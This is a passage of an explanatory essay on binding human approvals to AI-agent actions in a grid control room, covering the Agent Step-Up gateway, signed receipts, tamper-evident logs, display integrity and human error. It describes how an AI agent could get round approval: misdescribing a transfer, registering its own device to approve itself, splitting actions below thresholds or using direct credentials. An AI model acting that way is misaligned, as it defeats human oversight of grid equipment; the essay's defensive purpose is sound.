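An approval needs much less than a protected keyboard. Langweg and Kristiansen rely on a 1996 result from smart-card research that trusted output plus a single trusted bit of input is as good as trusted input. In their design, the user types a transaction on an untrusted computer, and the server sends it back to a protected display with a random number. If the transaction is correct, the user enters the one-time code that corresponds to that number. Malware can still fake the typing, but a faked transaction has no effect unless the user confirms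 it.

The dispatcher could therefore reduce the transfer from 12 to 10 megawatts on any keyboard, as long as the revised packet appears on the trusted display before approval. Only the final yes or no needs a protected button, such as one on a separate device.

Checking everything twice is tedious for people who fill in long forms all day. *IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) replaces the second check with a phone camera pointed at the computer screen. The phone reads the form as the user fills it in and sends its own copy to the server, which accepts the form only if that copy matches the one the computer submits. The phone also checks the labels, because malware could change "kW" to "MW" and leave the number alone. The prototype detected over 98% of the attacks in the researchers' tests. It needs a phone in a fixed position and a form with a known layout, and a control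 room could arrange both.

### From 12 megawatts to 120

Software might check the approval at 14:32:10 and send the command at 14:32:15. An attacker who can edit the pending request in those five seconds could change 12 megawatts to 120, and the log would still contain a genuine approval. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Approving "request 48213" does not prevent this, because the request keeps its number when its contents change.

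Comparing digests just before execution reveals the change, but the software must then execute the same copy that it checked. If it checks one copy and fetches another from a shared database, the data can still change between the two steps, though there is less time for that to happen. It is safer to take a private copy when the request arrives and execute that copy, much as the trusted computing base did in Digital's patent.

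A digest also doesn't protect anything the packet only refers to. If the packet contained only "apply switching plan B", someone could rewrite plan B after approval without changing the digest. When the gateway has access to the files, Kodathala and colleagues address the equivalent problem for file paths by working out which file a path leads to before computing the digest. The dispatcher's packet refers to `riverside/N-14`, and a database translates that name into an address on the control network. An attacker who edits the database could use a valid approval for N-14 to open N-41. The packet should therefore include the address or a digest of the database entry.

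The network can also change while the packet stays the same. S-3 may have had spare capacity at 14:31, but a factory on that feeder may have started its furnaces at 14:33. A signature can't detect this, so the controller should compare the current load on S-3 with its limit immediately before switching. The operating rules may have changed too. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), includes a digest of the rules in what the approver signs. The system that checks the approval must apply its current rules and refuse if their digest differs from the signed one.

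### The Agent Step-Up protocol

Kodathala and colleagues combined most of these protections in Agent Step-Up (ASU), the approval system behind the cards and phone tests described earlier. Its central part is a gateway, a server between the AI agent and the tools it wants to use. For the dispatcher's case, it would work like this:

1. The AI system sends the gateway a request to open N-14 and move 12 megawatts to S-3. The AI system holds only a token for its session, which cannot operate any equipment.
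2. The gateway converts the request to canonical form, computes the digest and applies its policy. The policy can allow the action, refuse it or require approval.
3. If the action needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the AI system an approval number. The AI system receives neither the card nor the data that the dispatcher will sign.
4. The dispatcher opens the approval page on a phone, directly from the gateway. The page shows the card, and the phone signs a value called the challenge.
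5. The gateway checks that the signature fits the dispatcher's public key and the gateway's own web address, and that the phone verified its user, for example by fingerprint. It keeps the signature as a receipt.
6. The AI system asks again, with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored action.

If the AI system sends 120 megawatts in step 6, the digest does not match and the gateway executes nothing. The AI system does not have to repeat the details, because the gateway already has them.

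The phone signs this challenge:

c = H(JCS(t, h, id, n, g))

H is the hash function SHA-256. JCS puts the five values, each labelled with the name of its field, into canonical form.

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| t (tag) | The purpose and version of the signature | Using a signature made for something else, such as a login |
| h (digest) | The digest of the stored action | Changing 12 megawatts to 120 |
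| id (approval number) | The number of this approval | Using the signature for a later, identical request |
| n (nonce) | A random value | Passing off an old signature as new |
| g (grant digest) | The digest of a standing permission, or empty if there is none | Adding or widening a permission after the dispatcher has signed |

Field names matter as well as values. If the gateway joined only the values, "48" followed by "213" would look the same as "482" followed by "13", and one signature could be valid for two different approvals.

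Step 6 must also work when two copies of the same request arrive almost simultaneously. If the gateway looked up the status first and updated it afterwards, the approval might still be marked unused at both lookups. ASU therefore checks and changes the status in one indivisible operation, which can succeed for only one copy.

The gateway marks the approval as used before executing the action, so a crash between the two steps uses up the approval and may leave N-14 closed. The opposite order would be worse, because a restarted gateway might execute the action again. Opening a breaker that is already open is harmless, but moving another 12 megawatts to S-3 could cause harm. After a crash, the dispatcher should check the breaker's actual position and, if necessary, approve a new request.

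Single use also depends on a shared record of used approvals. If the company's main and backup control centres keep separate lists, each could accept the same approval once. Schrock limits the single-use guarantee to systems that share one list, and notes that a receipt alone cannot rule out a second use elsewhere.

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in simulated attacks. Substituting the action or reusing the approval worked every time when an approval covered only the session, but never worked against ASU.

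### Closing the other routes to the breaker

These checks are useless if the AI system can reach N-14 without going through the gateway. For example, if it also has a password for the control software, it can send the command directly, without approval. Preventing this requires what Weng calls total mediation, in which every command, network connection, file change and tool call with real consequences must pass through the checker. Otherwise, the checker examines only what the agent submits. Weng would rely on the operating system to enforce this.

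Keeping passwords and keys away from the AI system is an effective way to close the direct route. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) observe that most agent software instead gives the agent a reusable key, so a single hidden instruction can lead to misuse that continues until somebody revokes the key. They cite an audit which found that 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents leaked credentials in exploitable ways.

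In this protocol, the agent only proposes an operation. The user signs the operation's digest, and a separate program called the custodian uses the key and returns the result. The custodian stores the key in encrypted form, and the user's approval contains what the custodian needs to decrypt it. A thief who copies the custodian's disk therefore cannot use the key. The key is briefly exposed in memory during each operation, which only special hardware can prevent.

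The place where the check happens determines who can get around it. Schrock's draft defines three classes of deployment:

| Class | Equivalent in the control room | Who can bypass the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The substation controller checks each approval itself | Only someone who controls the substation controller |
| Standard | A gateway in the control centre checks approvals and holds the key to the controller | Anyone who can change the gateway's code |
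| Basic | The controller obeys any command, and the receipts serve only for later audits | Anyone who can send a command |

The draft requires products to state their class in every receipt, because suppliers can easily present a proof about a protocol as a guarantee about an installation. The draft's own reference software does not yet include its class in receipts.

ASU can work in either of the first two ways. Instead of executing the action itself, the gateway can issue a short-lived signed token that contains the action's digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The substation controller then checks the token and ensures that it is used only once. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) also lets the protected system itself require approval for a particular operation. The controller could then require approval for any transfer above 10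 megawatts, even if the gateway's policy had allowed it.

Some other routes have to stay open because engineers need to operate breakers by hand and connect a maintenance laptop. The electricity company should list these routes, protect each one separately and make sure the AI system cannot use any of them. The attack on Binance apparently succeeded through an internal service of this kind, behind the approval step.

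### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues analysed ASU and six weaker designs with Tamarin, the program also used to find the inconsistencies in AP2. They wrote 53 lemmas, precise statements about what can or cannot happen in the model. All 53 came out as expected, including those the researchers expected to be false. The model allows any number of sessions, and the attacker controls the AI agent, chooses every request, and sees every signature and everything the gateway returns.

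For ASU, Tamarin proved that an action runs under an approval only if the person approved that action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that an outsider with only the public key can verify which action the approver's device signed.

The weaker designs help show what each mechanism contributes. Removing the step that marks an approval as used breaks only the single-use property. Replacing the passkey with a secret shared with the gateway breaks only the outsider's check.

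Most of the proofs also depend on up to three hypotheses. The researchers removed each in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Hypothesis | What fails without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted fields of the card | The AI system describes a 120-megawatt transfer as 12, and the dispatcher believes the description | The signature covers the real action |
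| Enrolment is closed, so only the rightful owner can register a person's first device | The AI system registers its own device in the name of a dispatcher who has none, then approves its own requests | Each approval still works only once |
| The page that shows the card is honest | The page shows one action while the phone signs another | The signature still shows which action the phone signed |

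None of these hypotheses is about cryptography. An electricity company can do a lot to secure enrolment, for example by having a security officer hand over the one-time token. Schrock adds a precaution against the company that runs the approval service, which cannot forge the dispatcher's signature but could register its own key under the dispatcher's name. The draft therefore calls for the organisation itself to sign the list of approvers. If the organisation delegates this, an administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry.

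It is harder to guarantee that the page accurately shows the action being signed. Schrock calls a mismatch between the two "the gravest risk in this protocol". For the most important actions, the draft requires the main details to appear on a second display that the approval service does not control. In the control room, the substation controller could send "N-14, 12 MW" to a small separate screen. The remaining hypothesis, about what people base their decisions on, is a matter for psychology.

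The proof also covers a model rather than the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which could contain errors. It treats the cryptography as unbreakable and leaves out expiry times. Ordinary software tests have to cover the rest, and the researchers wrote 410 of them.

### How existing agent software compares

Kodathala and colleagues also checked binding in the ten agent frameworks whose approval cards they had reviewed. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. They could check seven cases for a limit on the number of approval requests an agent could make in one run, and found no limit in any of them.

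None of the ten audited systems produced an approval record that a third party could verify. This finding comes from reading the software's interfaces, while the binding counts come from running it. The audit left out three well-known proprietary coding agents. An electricity company that buys an AI system should ask how its approvals work, because an "approve" button is little evidence that the approval is bound to the action the system executes.

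### Standing permissions and expiry

A dispatcher who must approve the same small transfer ten times a day will want to approve it once. In ASU, the approver can tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission, called a grant. The gateway writes the grant from the action on the card, so the AI system cannot influence its terms. The signed challenge includes the grant's digest.

Only an amount, up to a cap, and free text of limited length may vary within the permission. Everything else is fixed, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. The permission applies to one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. For example, the dispatcher might allow up to 12 megawatts at a time from N-14 to S-3, at most three times before 18:00 and no more than 20 megawatts in total. A request to use S-4 instead would need a new approval.

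A standing permission is riskier for switching than for routine emails, because the same action can be safe at noon and dangerous at five o'clock, so the controller's own check of the load on S-3 matters even more. The permission should also end when the operating rules change, and the dispatcher should be able to cancel it with one button.

Even without a standing permission, an AI system can avoid approval by splitting a large action into small ones. If transfers below 10 megawatts need no approval, it can request 5 megawatts ten times. ASU counters this by adding up recent actions. By default, five actions or $200 within ten minutes trigger a new approval request, which no standing permission can satisfy. In the researchers' tests, this limit always stopped an attack that split $500 into ten payments, which otherwise succeeded every time.

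The packet for N-14 expires at 14:36, and the controller must check this against its own clock when it executes the action. If it relied on the time of the dispatcher's click, someone could hold back the approved command until the evening and it would still run. The controller's clock also needs protection, because an attacker who can set it back can revive an expired approval.

The packet specifies a 30-minute transfer, so the controller must move the load back in a separate switching action after 15:00, long after the packet has expired. If the controller treated the return as a new command, it would refuse it, and the 12 megawatts would stay on S-3. The stored action should therefore include both the transfer and the return, with the expiry time applying only to the start.

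### Refusals and emergency overrides

Schrock's draft gives three possible results when the controller checks an approval: the evidence is satisfactory, there is a definite mismatch, or the result is indeterminate because something needed for the check, such as the list of revoked keys, is unavailable. An indeterminate result must never count as a pass. It is still worth separating from a mismatch, because a mismatch may mean an attack, while an indeterminate result usually means that someone should repair a connection.

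In security, a system "fails closed" if it refuses to act whenever it cannot complete a check. Programmers can easily do the opposite by accident. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for the web publishing system TYPO3, describes an AI agent feature that was supposed to record every approval. If it could not save the record, it logged a warning and continued, so the agent could take a destructive action with no record of who had approved it. The developers decided that such a failure must stop the action.

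Failing closed suits payments and deletions, which can usually wait. In an electricity network, refusing can also do harm. If S-3 is overheating and the approval server is down, the dispatcher needs to open a breaker anyway. Neither ASU nor Schrock's draft defines an emergency override, so the electricity company has to design its own. It could follow these rules:

- The override uses separate controls that the AI system cannot reach.
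- It covers only a short list of protective actions, such as opening a breaker.
- It sounds an alarm in the control room and notifies a supervisor.
- It saves a record locally if the central log is unavailable, and labels the action as an override and not as an approval.
- Someone reviews every use within a day.

An attacker may try to shut down the approval server so that the dispatcher uses the override. The override should therefore never execute a pending recommendation from the AI system. The dispatcher should have to choose the breaker from the network diagram, without a pre-filled form. Frequent overrides would also be a sign that the normal procedure is too slow or unreliable.

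### Receipts

After the switching, the company may have to show a regulator who approved it. A receipt lets the regulator check this without access to the company's systems. In ASU, the receipt is essentially the phone's signature, which anyone with the dispatcher's public key and the gateway's web domain can verify offline. Verification took about 0.14 milliseconds in the researchers' tests.

Schrock defines a longer receipt that contains the action, the signed approvals, a record that the approval is now used up, and proof that a log contains the receipt. An auditor who already has the log's public key and a trusted list of approvers can check several things offline:

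- the signatures fit this exact action;
- every key was valid when the approver received the request;
- nobody approved their own request;
- enough people approved, and they did so before the deadline.

The draft also has approvers sign their refusals. If the dispatcher rejected N-41 at 14:20 and a colleague approved it at 14:50, an investigator could see both decisions.

Some switching orders need a supervisor's signature as well as the dispatcher's. An attacker might then combine the dispatcher's approval of the current request with the supervisor's approval of an identical one from an hour ago. Schrock prevents this with a random number shared by everyone who approves a given request. The system that checks the approvals, or another system it trusts, issues the number, so whoever submits the signatures cannot choose it.

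A receipt is evidence of a past approval and cannot authorise anything new. If the company revokes the dispatcher's key an hour later, the receipt still passes the offline check, which is correct for an audit but would be dangerous for a new command.

### Tamper-evident logs

An attacker who cannot forge a receipt may try to delete it. A hash-chained log makes this visible by including the previous digest in each new one:

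eᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record and eᵢ₋₁ is the digest from the previous entry. Deleting or editing an earlier record changes every digest after it. Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute all the later digests. Removing the most recent entries also goes undetected unless somebody else has a copy of the latest digest.

ASU adds a secret key to the calculation, so an intruder without that key cannot rebuild the chain. But an auditor needs the same key to check the chain, and anyone with the key can rewrite the log. Schrock's draft therefore rules out shared secrets for anything an outsider must verify. Instead, the log's operator signs with a private key, and auditors check the signature with the public key.

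The draft also arranges the records in a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until a single one represents the whole log. An auditor can then verify that a record belongs to the log without reading the rest of it. For a log of 90,210 entries, the size in the draft's example, the check needs at most 17 other digests, because 17 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2^17 (131,072) entries.

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of the log, both correctly signed, and show one to the regulator and the other to the company. To detect this, outsiders have to compare the digests they received. The draft recommends independent witnesses that countersign the log's latest digest after checking that the new version extends the old one. Several servers run by the same company do not count as independent. An electricity company could send the digest every hour to its regulator and a neighbouring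 network operator.

The log should also record what happened to the equipment. An approval marked as used shows only that the system accepted it for execution, but the breaker may have jammed. A signed reading of N-14's position and the load on S-3 a minute later would show an investigator whether the 12 megawatts moved.

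## Live displays in control rooms and cockpits

Once N-14 is open, the dispatcher goes back to watching the network diagram, where hundreds of loads, voltages and breaker positions change every few seconds. Nobody approves these values one by one, but the dispatcher relies on them to judge the next recommendation. Unlike an approval card, which has to be right about one action, a live display has to stay right as the network changes, and it can become wrong if it stops updating.

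Suppose the link to the substation fails at 14:40, when S-3 is at 74% of its limit. If the diagram still shows 74% at 15:10, the dispatcher may move more load onto a feeder that is now full. Each value therefore needs an origin, the time of measurement and a sign that it is still being updated. The software can calculate a reading's age and mark it as stale when

t_now − t_measured > k × p

p is the normal interval between readings, and k is the number of intervals the operator can tolerate. If readings arrive every two seconds and k = 3, the mark appears after six seconds.

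The timestamp on each reading has to come from the sensor or a device next to it. If the control room's server adds the time when a reading arrives, a replayed reading looks new. Many industrial systems also send a value only when it changes, so a lack of updates can mean either that the value is steady or that the link is broken. Regular messages confirming that the link works distinguish the two cases. A ticking clock in the corner of the screen shows only that the display program is running.

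### How Stuxnet deceived the operators

Stuxnet was malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. It took over industrial controllers, the small computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks in its code, which hid the sabotage in different ways.

The first attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges:

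1. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
2. It fed them in a loop to the controller's legitimate program, which passed them on to the control room's screens and software alarms.
3. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out.

Separate pressure controllers should have opened relief valves. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the pressure sensors' calibration so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

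The second attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in total. The attack suspended the controller's legitimate program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory did not change, and any screen that took its data from there would have shown the old values. An unchanged reading would not have looked odd, because the speed is normally constant. Staff might have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. This attack did not replay recorded data, contrary to many accounts.

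In both attacks, the displayed values were not fresh, and the operators could not tell. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, partly because there is no public information on how many controllers it infected.

Readings signed by the sensors, with a time and sequence number, would have exposed both the loop and the frozen speeds. Signatures from the controllers would not have been enough, because the malware had taken over the controllers and could have used their keys to sign old readings with new times. Even with sensor signatures, operators would have needed an independent sensor to notice if the malware had changed a sensor's calibration.

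Software can also check for exact repetition. Real pressure readings vary slightly at random, whereas a 21-second loop repeats the same pattern nearly six times in two minutes. A more careful attacker could add artificial variation, so this check is only a supplement.

According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), hackers linked to Iran have disrupted controllers in American water, energy and local government facilities since at least March 2026. They manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting operators. For one manufacturer's controllers, the FBI recommends turning a physical switch to the "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program.

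### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning centre, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

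The attack was a test scenario. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion and says that software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

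The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could have taken less. Direct checks with radar sites showed no missiles.

The data in this case were recent and undamaged, and the screens drew them correctly, but their origin was wrong because they came from a simulation. A signature would have helped only if the simulation had its own key and the live displays rejected data signed with that key. If NORAD's computers had signed everything they sent out, the simulated attack would have had a valid signature too.

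NORAD responded by moving its testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. An electricity company can likewise run its training simulator on its own network with its own keys, and label every simulated value. IEC 61850, a family of standards for substation communication, already includes a flag for simulated messages. Either the screen must show this flag, or the live system must reject flagged messages.

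A second type of false alarm followed seven months later. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines.

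The command posts realised within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons:

- the displays connected directly to the satellites and radars showed nothing;
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack;
- different command posts received different numbers.

Only the first of these would work reliably against a deliberate attacker, who could show every command post the same plausible but false attack. The November scenario was closer to that case. Stuxnet went further and interfered with the readings themselves.

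After June 1980, NORAD added a checksum (a short number computed from a message to detect errors), gave the test messages a different format, and installed a display that let it see what it was sending, which it could not do before. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers also had to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

### Checking what the screen has drawn

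Engineers use similar checks inside a single display. In many cars, for example, the brake warning light is now an icon on a screen. A check of that icon can work like this:

1. Engineers compute the checksum of the correctly drawn icon in advance.
2. When the brakes report a fault, the graphics software draws the icon.
3. The display hardware computes the checksum of that part of the picture just before sending it to the panel.
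4. An independent monitor compares the two numbers. If they differ, it gives another warning or switches the screen off.

A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases. But a frozen picture also has a correct checksum, so the monitor must check that new frames keep arriving, for instance with a counter in each frame.

A load reading has thousands of possible values, so one stored checksum is not enough. The monitor can store a checksum for each digit, or draw the number a second time and compare the results. It can also read back what the first program drew. In a cockpit, for example, a second processor can take the drawing commands for the artificial horizon, calculate the pitch and roll they represent, and compare these with the sensor data. These methods can still miss a fault in the panel itself, because they check the picture before it reaches the panel.

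Airliners have standby instruments for attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll), speed and altitude. These are most useful when they have their own sensors and power supply, because a standby screen that gets its data from the main computer would repeat that computer's errors.

Safety standards limit how often a display may show false information undetected. US aviation guidance treats a false attitude on both pilots' main displays as potentially catastrophic, so its probability must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, compared with about one in ten million for a false attitude on one display. Losing both main displays is usually less serious than having both show a false attitude, because the pilots can see the loss and turn to the standby instrument.

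The car safety standard ISO 26262 has four levels, from A to D. At level B, which is common for dashboard warnings, the recommended limit for dangerous random hardware failures is one per ten million hours. At level D it is one per hundred million hours.

### Why an attacker can pass these checks

These probabilities describe random faults. Suppose each of two displays shows an undetected false value once in 100,000 hours. If the faults are independent, the chance that both do so in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if both displays run the same software, they are not independent, just as Bybit's three signers were not, and an attacker who finds one flaw can alter both at once.

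Ordinary checksums have no secret key, so an attacker can compute them. Someone who changes N-41 to N-14 on the screen can keep the checksum the same by also making invisible colour changes to a few dozen other pixels in the checked area. A keyed checksum prevents this if the attacker cannot get the key or use the program that holds it.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the display. Stuxnet's 21-second loop of false readings would have passed any check of the pixels, because the screen would have drawn the readings correctly. A display that meets a safety standard therefore still needs a security analysis. Aviation and the car industry have separate security standards, DO-326A and ISO/SAE 21434.

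The safety equipment can still make an attack harder. A monitor on its own processor gives an attacker another component to compromise, which is especially difficult if nobody can update it remotely. A standby meter wired directly to its own sensor is even better. As with a second approval terminal, the backup should not share administrator accounts with the main system.

### Adding the AI system's recommendation

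Official guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, also emphasises independent checks. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. The guidance, which is voluntary, states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or with their own senses, and keeping a person involved when AI actively controls equipment.

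The agencies also prefer that the control network push data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. Readings should therefore travel from the substation to the dispatcher's network diagram without passing through the AI system. A copy goes to the AI system over a one-way link, and the system's recommendations come back by a separate, restricted route. If the AI system fails or an attacker takes it over, the dispatcher still has the original readings.

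The screen has to keep the two kinds of information apart. The guidance suggests that tools for monitoring AI should ideally appear on operators' existing screens. This saves the dispatcher from watching another monitor, but makes it easier to mistake a forecast for a measurement. Control rooms already have a version of this problem, because their software often fills in missing readings with estimates. The diagram could give each source a fixed style:

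| Source | How the diagram shows it |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Solid text, with the age of the reading if it is late |
| Calculation from other readings | Italic text with the label "estimated" |
| Value typed in by a person | The person's initials and the time |
| AI forecast | A separate panel, with the system's name and the time of the forecast |
| Simulator | Nothing on the live system; a permanent border on the training system |

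The trusted display software should choose each value's style based on its verified source. If the AI system could write to the measurement database, its forecast would appear in the solid text used for measurements. The company also needs to log the AI system's actions under a separate identity, as the 2025 guidance recommends, so that an investigator can distinguish them from those of people and other machines.

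On a live approval card, the recommended action must not change while the dispatcher reads it, because the signature covers exactly that content. The current load on S-3 must keep updating, so the card can show it in a separate live area, for example "60% when recommended, 74% now". If the load crosses the limit, the software should disable the "approve" button and explain why, without altering the recommendation.

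### Signing at a rate the equipment can bear

Most industrial networks do not sign their messages. In guidance quoted by MeriTalk, CISA warned in February 2026 that attackers can impersonate a device or alter messages sent to it. Secure versions of the usual protocols have existed for more than two decades, but few operators use them. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, is that many operators wrongly assumed secure communication meant encrypting everything, although a system can sign messages and leave them readable.

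CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published with other US agencies in April 2026, says signing is usually more important than encryption on these networks. It also notes that signed but unencrypted messages remain readable if a certificate expires, so operations need not stop, whereas an expired certificate could cut off encrypted data.

Signing every reading separately can still be too slow. Some substation equipment sends 4,000 samples of current and voltage a second. If a small processor needs one millisecond per signature, it would take four seconds to sign one second of samples. The dispatcher's diagram needs far fewer readings from each substation. Suppose it shows 10,000 values from 100 substations and updates them every two seconds. Signing each value would take 5,000 signatures a second across the network. If each substation instead signed all its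 values in one message, the network would need 50 signatures a second.

However, losing one message delays all of that substation's values, and the first value in each batch has to wait for the last. A delay of a second or two is acceptable on a diagram, but not for automatic protection equipment, which may have to react within milliseconds. Such equipment can use a checksum with a shared secret key, which is much faster to compute. Like the bank readers' codes, this checksum does not prove to an outsider who produced it.

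Old controllers may be unable to sign their data. CISA's 2026 guidance suggests putting a gateway in front of them to add this protection. This stops an intruder on the network beyond the gateway from altering readings, but it would also have protected Stuxnet's readings, which would have been false before they reached the gateway.

### What to show when a check fails

S-3 could start to overheat just as the signature check on its load readings fails. If the screen then went blank, the dispatcher would lose the value they need most, but if it showed the reading as usual, the number might be one an attacker chose.

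How a display should handle an untrusted reading depends on whether another source exists. Cockpit displays often replace an untrusted attitude reading with a warning flag, because the pilots have a standby instrument. If two speed readings disagree, the display may show both with an alert, since the pilots may be able to work out which is wrong. In a control room, the dispatcher should see readings from another sensor first, if there is one. Otherwise, a value clearly marked as unverified is usually better than nothing.

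Removing data without telling the operator can be dangerous. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the crew let the aircraft stall. French investigators found that when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings behind the stall warning as invalid. The warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled, and could return when the crew lowered the nose and the measured speed rose. The check worked as designed, but pilots could easily have thought the silence meant the stall was over.

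The display should therefore distinguish between failures and treat measurements differently from recommendations:

| Failure | Load on S-3 | AI recommendation that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| No new reading | Last value in grey, with its age | Suspended |
| Expired certificate, but the signature matches | Current value, marked "certificate expired" | Suspended until someone renews the certificate |
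| Signature does not match | Warning and a reading from another sensor; the unverified value only if there is no other | Rejected, with a security alarm |
| Two sensors disagree | Both values | Suspended |

Suspending a recommendation does little harm if the dispatcher can still act without it. Under the 2025 guidance, operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and plan how to bypass an AI system that fails. CISA's 2026 guidance calls emergency access "non-negotiable", which supports keeping manual controls available even when the signature checks are down. As with the emergency override, an attacker may cause failures on purpose, so unverified values should never make an AI recommendation eligible for approval.

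False alarms also limit how strict the display can be. Checking 10,000 separate signatures every two seconds means 432 million checks a day. If one in a million fails by accident, the dispatcher gets 432 warnings a day. One signature per substation would cut that to about four. The display could put a small mark next to the values after the first failure and sound the alarm only after a second, which would remove most of the remaining false alarms.

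An expired certificate on a shared gateway can make the checks on hundreds of values fail at once, and they will keep failing until someone replaces the certificate. The software should combine these failures into one message that names the gateway.

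## Whether approvers notice what the display shows

Even if every signature and display check works as designed, the dispatcher can still open N-41 by approving an accurate card without noticing the number. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. Most of these experiments involved bank customers, web users or volunteers who supervised an AI agent. Control-room staff have more training but also see far more routine requests, so they could do better or worse.

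### Altered bank transfers

In the 2000s, many banks began to confirm transfers by text message. The message contained the destination account number, the amount and a one-time code. Customers were supposed to check the details and type the code into the bank's website only if the details were right. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this method with 92 people. In some transfers, the researchers changed the destination account, as malware on the customer's computer might, and the text message showed the changed number.

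According to a later summary in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), 21% of participants failed to notice the attack when half the digits of the account number were different. When only one digit in eight was different, 61% of the attacks succeeded. The phone displayed accurate information every time, so a better display path would not have helped.

In *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) simulated two versions of a small confirmation device, one with only a display and one that also spoke the account number and amount. Ten students made five transfers with each version, and in one of the five the bank's server changed one digit of the account number. Seven students missed the change with the display-only version, and four missed it with the speaking version. All ten used the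 display-only version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A larger trial with paid online participants gave worse results. Only 413 of 2,249 submissions were usable. In these, 12% of people using the silent version noticed the altered transfer, compared with 33% of those using the speaking version. The researchers suspect that many participants accepted everything to get their money sooner. That makes the numbers a less reliable measure of what people can see, but a dispatcher near the end of a busy shift may also rush through approvals.

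People can also check against the wrong source. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the confirmation method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and also showed the false number on the web page that asked for the code. Many participants compared their device with that page instead of the invoice, so the numbers matched. A majority did not check at all. Participants with a technical background were less likely to be deceived.

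The control room could reduce this risk by leaving the details off the workstation's approval page when the dispatcher approves on a phone, so that the dispatcher has to read them on the phone. Haupert and Gabert found that one German savings bank did this in 2019 for customers with a chipTAN reader, but not for those who got their codes by text message or app.

These error rates may not carry over to the dispatcher, who has a shorter name to check but no invoice to check it against.

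### Missing signs and repeated warnings

People are particularly bad at noticing when something is missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), 67 bank customers logged in several times to a website that looked more suspicious each time. When the researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, nobody withheld their password. The researchers then removed the personal image that customers had chosen to recognise the genuine site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still typed their passwords. Similarly, in the experiment by Filyanov and colleagues, students entered their PINs while a red bar warned them not to.

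Warnings that interrupt the user work better than a missing image. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large 2013 study of browser warnings, in which users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Both browsers have since redesigned their warnings, but the contrast with the missing image is large enough to matter for the approval card. If the renderer finds a problem, it should interrupt the dispatcher with a warning or disable the "approve" button, rather than just omit a green tick.

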